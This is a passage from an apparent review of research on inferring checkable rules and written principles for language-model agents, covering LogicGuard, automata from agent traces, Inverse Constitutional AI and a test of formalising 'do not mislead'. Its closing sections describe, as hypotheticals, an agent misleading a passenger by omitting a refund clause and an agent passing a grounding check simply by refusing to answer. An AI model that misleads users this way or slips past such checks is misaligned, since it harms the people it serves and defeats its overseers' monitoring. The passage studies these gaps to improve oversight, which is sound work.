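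A translation can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that language models produce valid LTL more than 90% of the time, but that in one system the share of formulas with the intended meaning ranged from 44% to 86%, depending on how much help the model had with ambiguous wording. The gap between validity and correctness was wider for the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes planning problems. GPT-4o's output was valid 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are probably much better.

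### Rules proposed from an agent's own behaviour

Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, come closest to inferring formulas from the traces of a language-model agent. One model, the actor, chooses actions such as "mine stone" or "pick up the plate". A second model, the critic, reads the finished trace and proposes LTL rules of the form

G(condition → X restriction),

where the restriction requires or forbids an action at the next step. One learned rule says that an agent with a wooden pickaxe must not make another. On later attempts, a program checks each action against the rules and asks the actor to choose again if it breaks one.

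The critic looks for actions that the environment rejected with an error message, actions that wasted effort, and situations where the existing rules left the actor with no permitted action. The condition in each rule must have been true at some point in the trace, so a person can find the events that led to the rule.

Gokhale and colleagues tested this in two simulated environments. On 100 household tasks, the actor's completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. The critic worked for up to two rounds on the tasks the actor had failed, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

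The other test was to mine a diamond in Minecraft, starting with nothing. Without the critic, one planner succeeded in four of five runs, taking 45.5 actions on average. With the critic's rules, it succeeded in all five and took 35.8 actions on average, and the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%. A second planner never made even a wooden tool without the critic, but mined a diamond in all five runs with it. Five runs is a small sample, but the second planner's improvement is too large to be luck.

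As with the other methods for inferring formulas, the results depended heavily on the propositions. Gokhale and colleagues wrote them by hand for Minecraft and generated them automatically for the household tasks, where unsuitable propositions were the most common cause of failure. If the task is to put four plates into four boxes, one in each, the generated propositions treat every plate and box as a separate object, so the critic's formula has to cover 24 arrangements. A proposition such as "every box has a plate" would make the rule trivial.

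These rules, which a model inferred from behaviour, are readable and enforceable, but they mostly describe how the environment works and how to avoid wasting time in it. Minecraft returns an error when an agent tries to mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe, but a customer-service system doesn't when an agent tells a customer something misleading, so the trace contains no sign that anything went wrong. To learn a norm from traces, the critic would need demonstrations by people who follow it or labels from people who know it. Gokhale and colleagues suggest annotated expert traces as a next step.

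The system also drops a rule that keeps blocking the actor. This makes sense for a rule based on a guess about efficiency, since the guess may be wrong, but it would be a poor policy for a rule about verifying identity.

*RIMRULE* (2026) describes a method that compares an agent's failed attempts at using tools with correct traces. A model proposes readable rules that would have prevented each failure, and the method keeps a compact set of useful ones. These rules are also meant to help the agent complete the task correctly.

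*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses only positive examples. Its method builds a small state machine showing which steps directly follow which, then uses it to predict an agent's next step and to stop runs that are likely to fail. Such a machine describes what agents usually do, which may differ from what they are allowed to do. Suppose one recorded agent verifies a customer, checks the stock and issues a refund, while another only checks the stock for a passer-by. If the machine has one state for each tool, it will accept an agent that checks the stock and then issues a refund without verifying anyone, because the recordings include both a run that starts with a stock check and a refund that directly follows one.

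Very few studies in this field infer rules. Of the 38 that Dantas and colleagues review, eight are mainly about specification. Five of these translate ordinary language into formulas, two concern planning languages, and one trains models on written principles. None of the eight infers rules from traces. *LogicGuard*, which Dantas and colleagues class as a method of enforcement, appears to be the only one of the 38 whose rules come from an agent's behaviour.

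These counts are approximate because a later check found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed. Even so, Dantas and colleagues call mining rules from demonstrations "nascent" and list it among ten open problems. So there is almost no evidence, for language-model agents, on whether an inferred formula matches what a demonstrator meant.

### Written principles inferred from preferences

The most widely used rules for language models are in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a model judges responses against a list of written principles, and its judgements help train another model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish longer documents about how their models should behave.

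Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with people's choices between pairs of responses, data that would normally train a reward model, which is hard to inspect. They then look for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce those choices. In outline:

1. Show a model each pair and the person's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it.
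2. Group similar principles and keep one from each group.
3. Ask the model which response each principle favours in every pair, and compare its answers with the people's choices.
4. Discard principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and keep those with the most right answers after subtracting the wrong ones.

A typical principle is "select the more polite output". To test the method, Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a set of human choices, so that the worse response counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with principles inferred from 65 other pairs, so the principles carried information about the data. With the original labels, the principles made almost no difference, because GPT-4o already shared most people's preferences. High agreement in that case is little evidence of whether the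 principles explain the choices.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their list of principles loses information and that other lists might work equally well. Inferred rewards and formulas have the same ambiguity. The principles are also closer to a readable reward than to constraints, because a principle such as "Select the more polite output" ranks two responses and forbids neither.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of principles isn't by itself a rule for making decisions. Suppose the list favours politeness, brevity and accuracy. If response A is more polite and shorter, but response B is more accurate, a majority vote across the principles selects A, while giving accuracy priority selects B.

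Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of applying the same principles, a language model acting as judge and a simple majority vote, across three sets of preference data and six combinations of models. The two methods reached the same verdict only 73% of the time. The judge matched people's choices in 64.5% of new pairs and the majority vote in 60.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the judge's extra accuracy may come from its own preferences rather than from the principles.

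The principles' wording was also open to interpretation. When two models both rated a principle as relevant to a pair of responses, they agreed 72% of the time on which response it favoured. A single model gave the same answer 81% of the time when asked again. An overseer might interpret the principle differently from the models.

They also tested a refined method that discards weak principles early and has a model rewrite borderline ones using examples where they succeed and fail. The judge and the majority vote then agreed 78% of the time and were almost equally accurate, at 65.5% and 64.6%. Better principles therefore allow a simple counting rule, which anyone can check, to replace most of the judge's hidden weighing. (The count still relies on a model to decide which response each principle favours.)

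The form of the combining rule affects how readable it is. A majority vote over many principles is hard to audit when written as a decision tree. Clifford and colleagues prove that the tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves for d principles, or at least 32,768 leaves for 31 principles. A rule that goes through the 31 principles in a fixed order of priority needs only 63 leaves.

Other researchers have changed how the principles are found. Clifford and colleagues cite Movva and others, who use sparse autoencoders to describe preference data, and Kingslin and others, who have models debate the principles from different points of view.

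### A norm that resists formalisation

Once someone has defined its propositions, a rule such as "never issue a refund before verifying the customer's identity" has one meaning, and a program can check it in every log, but it covers only refunds. A norm such as "do not mislead" applies to anything the agent might say, including in situations that nobody anticipated. However, people and models can disagree about whether a particular answer is misleading, and the norm can conflict with others, such as being brief. Dantas and colleagues note that nobody can prove that a model has complied with a principle of this kind.

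Elkoussy and Perez tested a formula that covers part of the second norm. The formula requires every name, file path and number in the agent's answer to appear in the result of an earlier tool call. They asked three models where to find particular functions in 16 software projects, collected 1,917 traces, and had another language model judge whether the tool results supported each answer.

The formula and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the traces. The formula passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%, and two unrelated tests with those pass rates would agree about 75% of the time by chance. These figures imply that the judge accepted only about one in eight of the answers that satisfied the formula, and that the formula rejected more than half of the answers that the judge accepted. Elkoussy and Perez nevertheless describe the formula as a necessary condition for the judge's approval.

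The errors in both directions have clear causes. An agent that refuses to answer satisfies the formula because its reply contains no names to check, while an agent that gives the right file path from memory violates it. With ordinary instructions, the largest model answered correctly about half the time, and every correct answer violated the formula. Answering without checking may be bad practice, but a correct answer doesn't mislead anyone about where the function is.

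An answer can also mislead even when every item in it comes from a tool. Suppose a passenger asks about a refund for a flight the airline has cancelled. The fare is marked non-refundable in the booking record, but a line further down allows refunds for cancelled flights. If the agent mentions only the first fact, its answer satisfies the formula and the passenger wrongly gives up. To rule this out, a formula would need a proposition such as "the answer leaves out something that would change the passenger's mind", which is about as hard to define as "misleading".

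A designer can instead formalise particular consequences of the norm. For example, "never tell a customer that a refund has gone through unless the refund tool has reported success" is

G(says_refunded → O refund_succeeded).

The log records whether the refund succeeded, but a language model would usually have to judge whether the agent told the customer that it had, because that depends on the meaning of the agent's words. Models would probably disagree less about this narrow question than about which of two responses is more honest, but a designer would need to measure how often the judge is wrong before relying on the rule. The rule also covers only one way of misleading a customer, and it would not help the passenger whose flight the airline cancelled.
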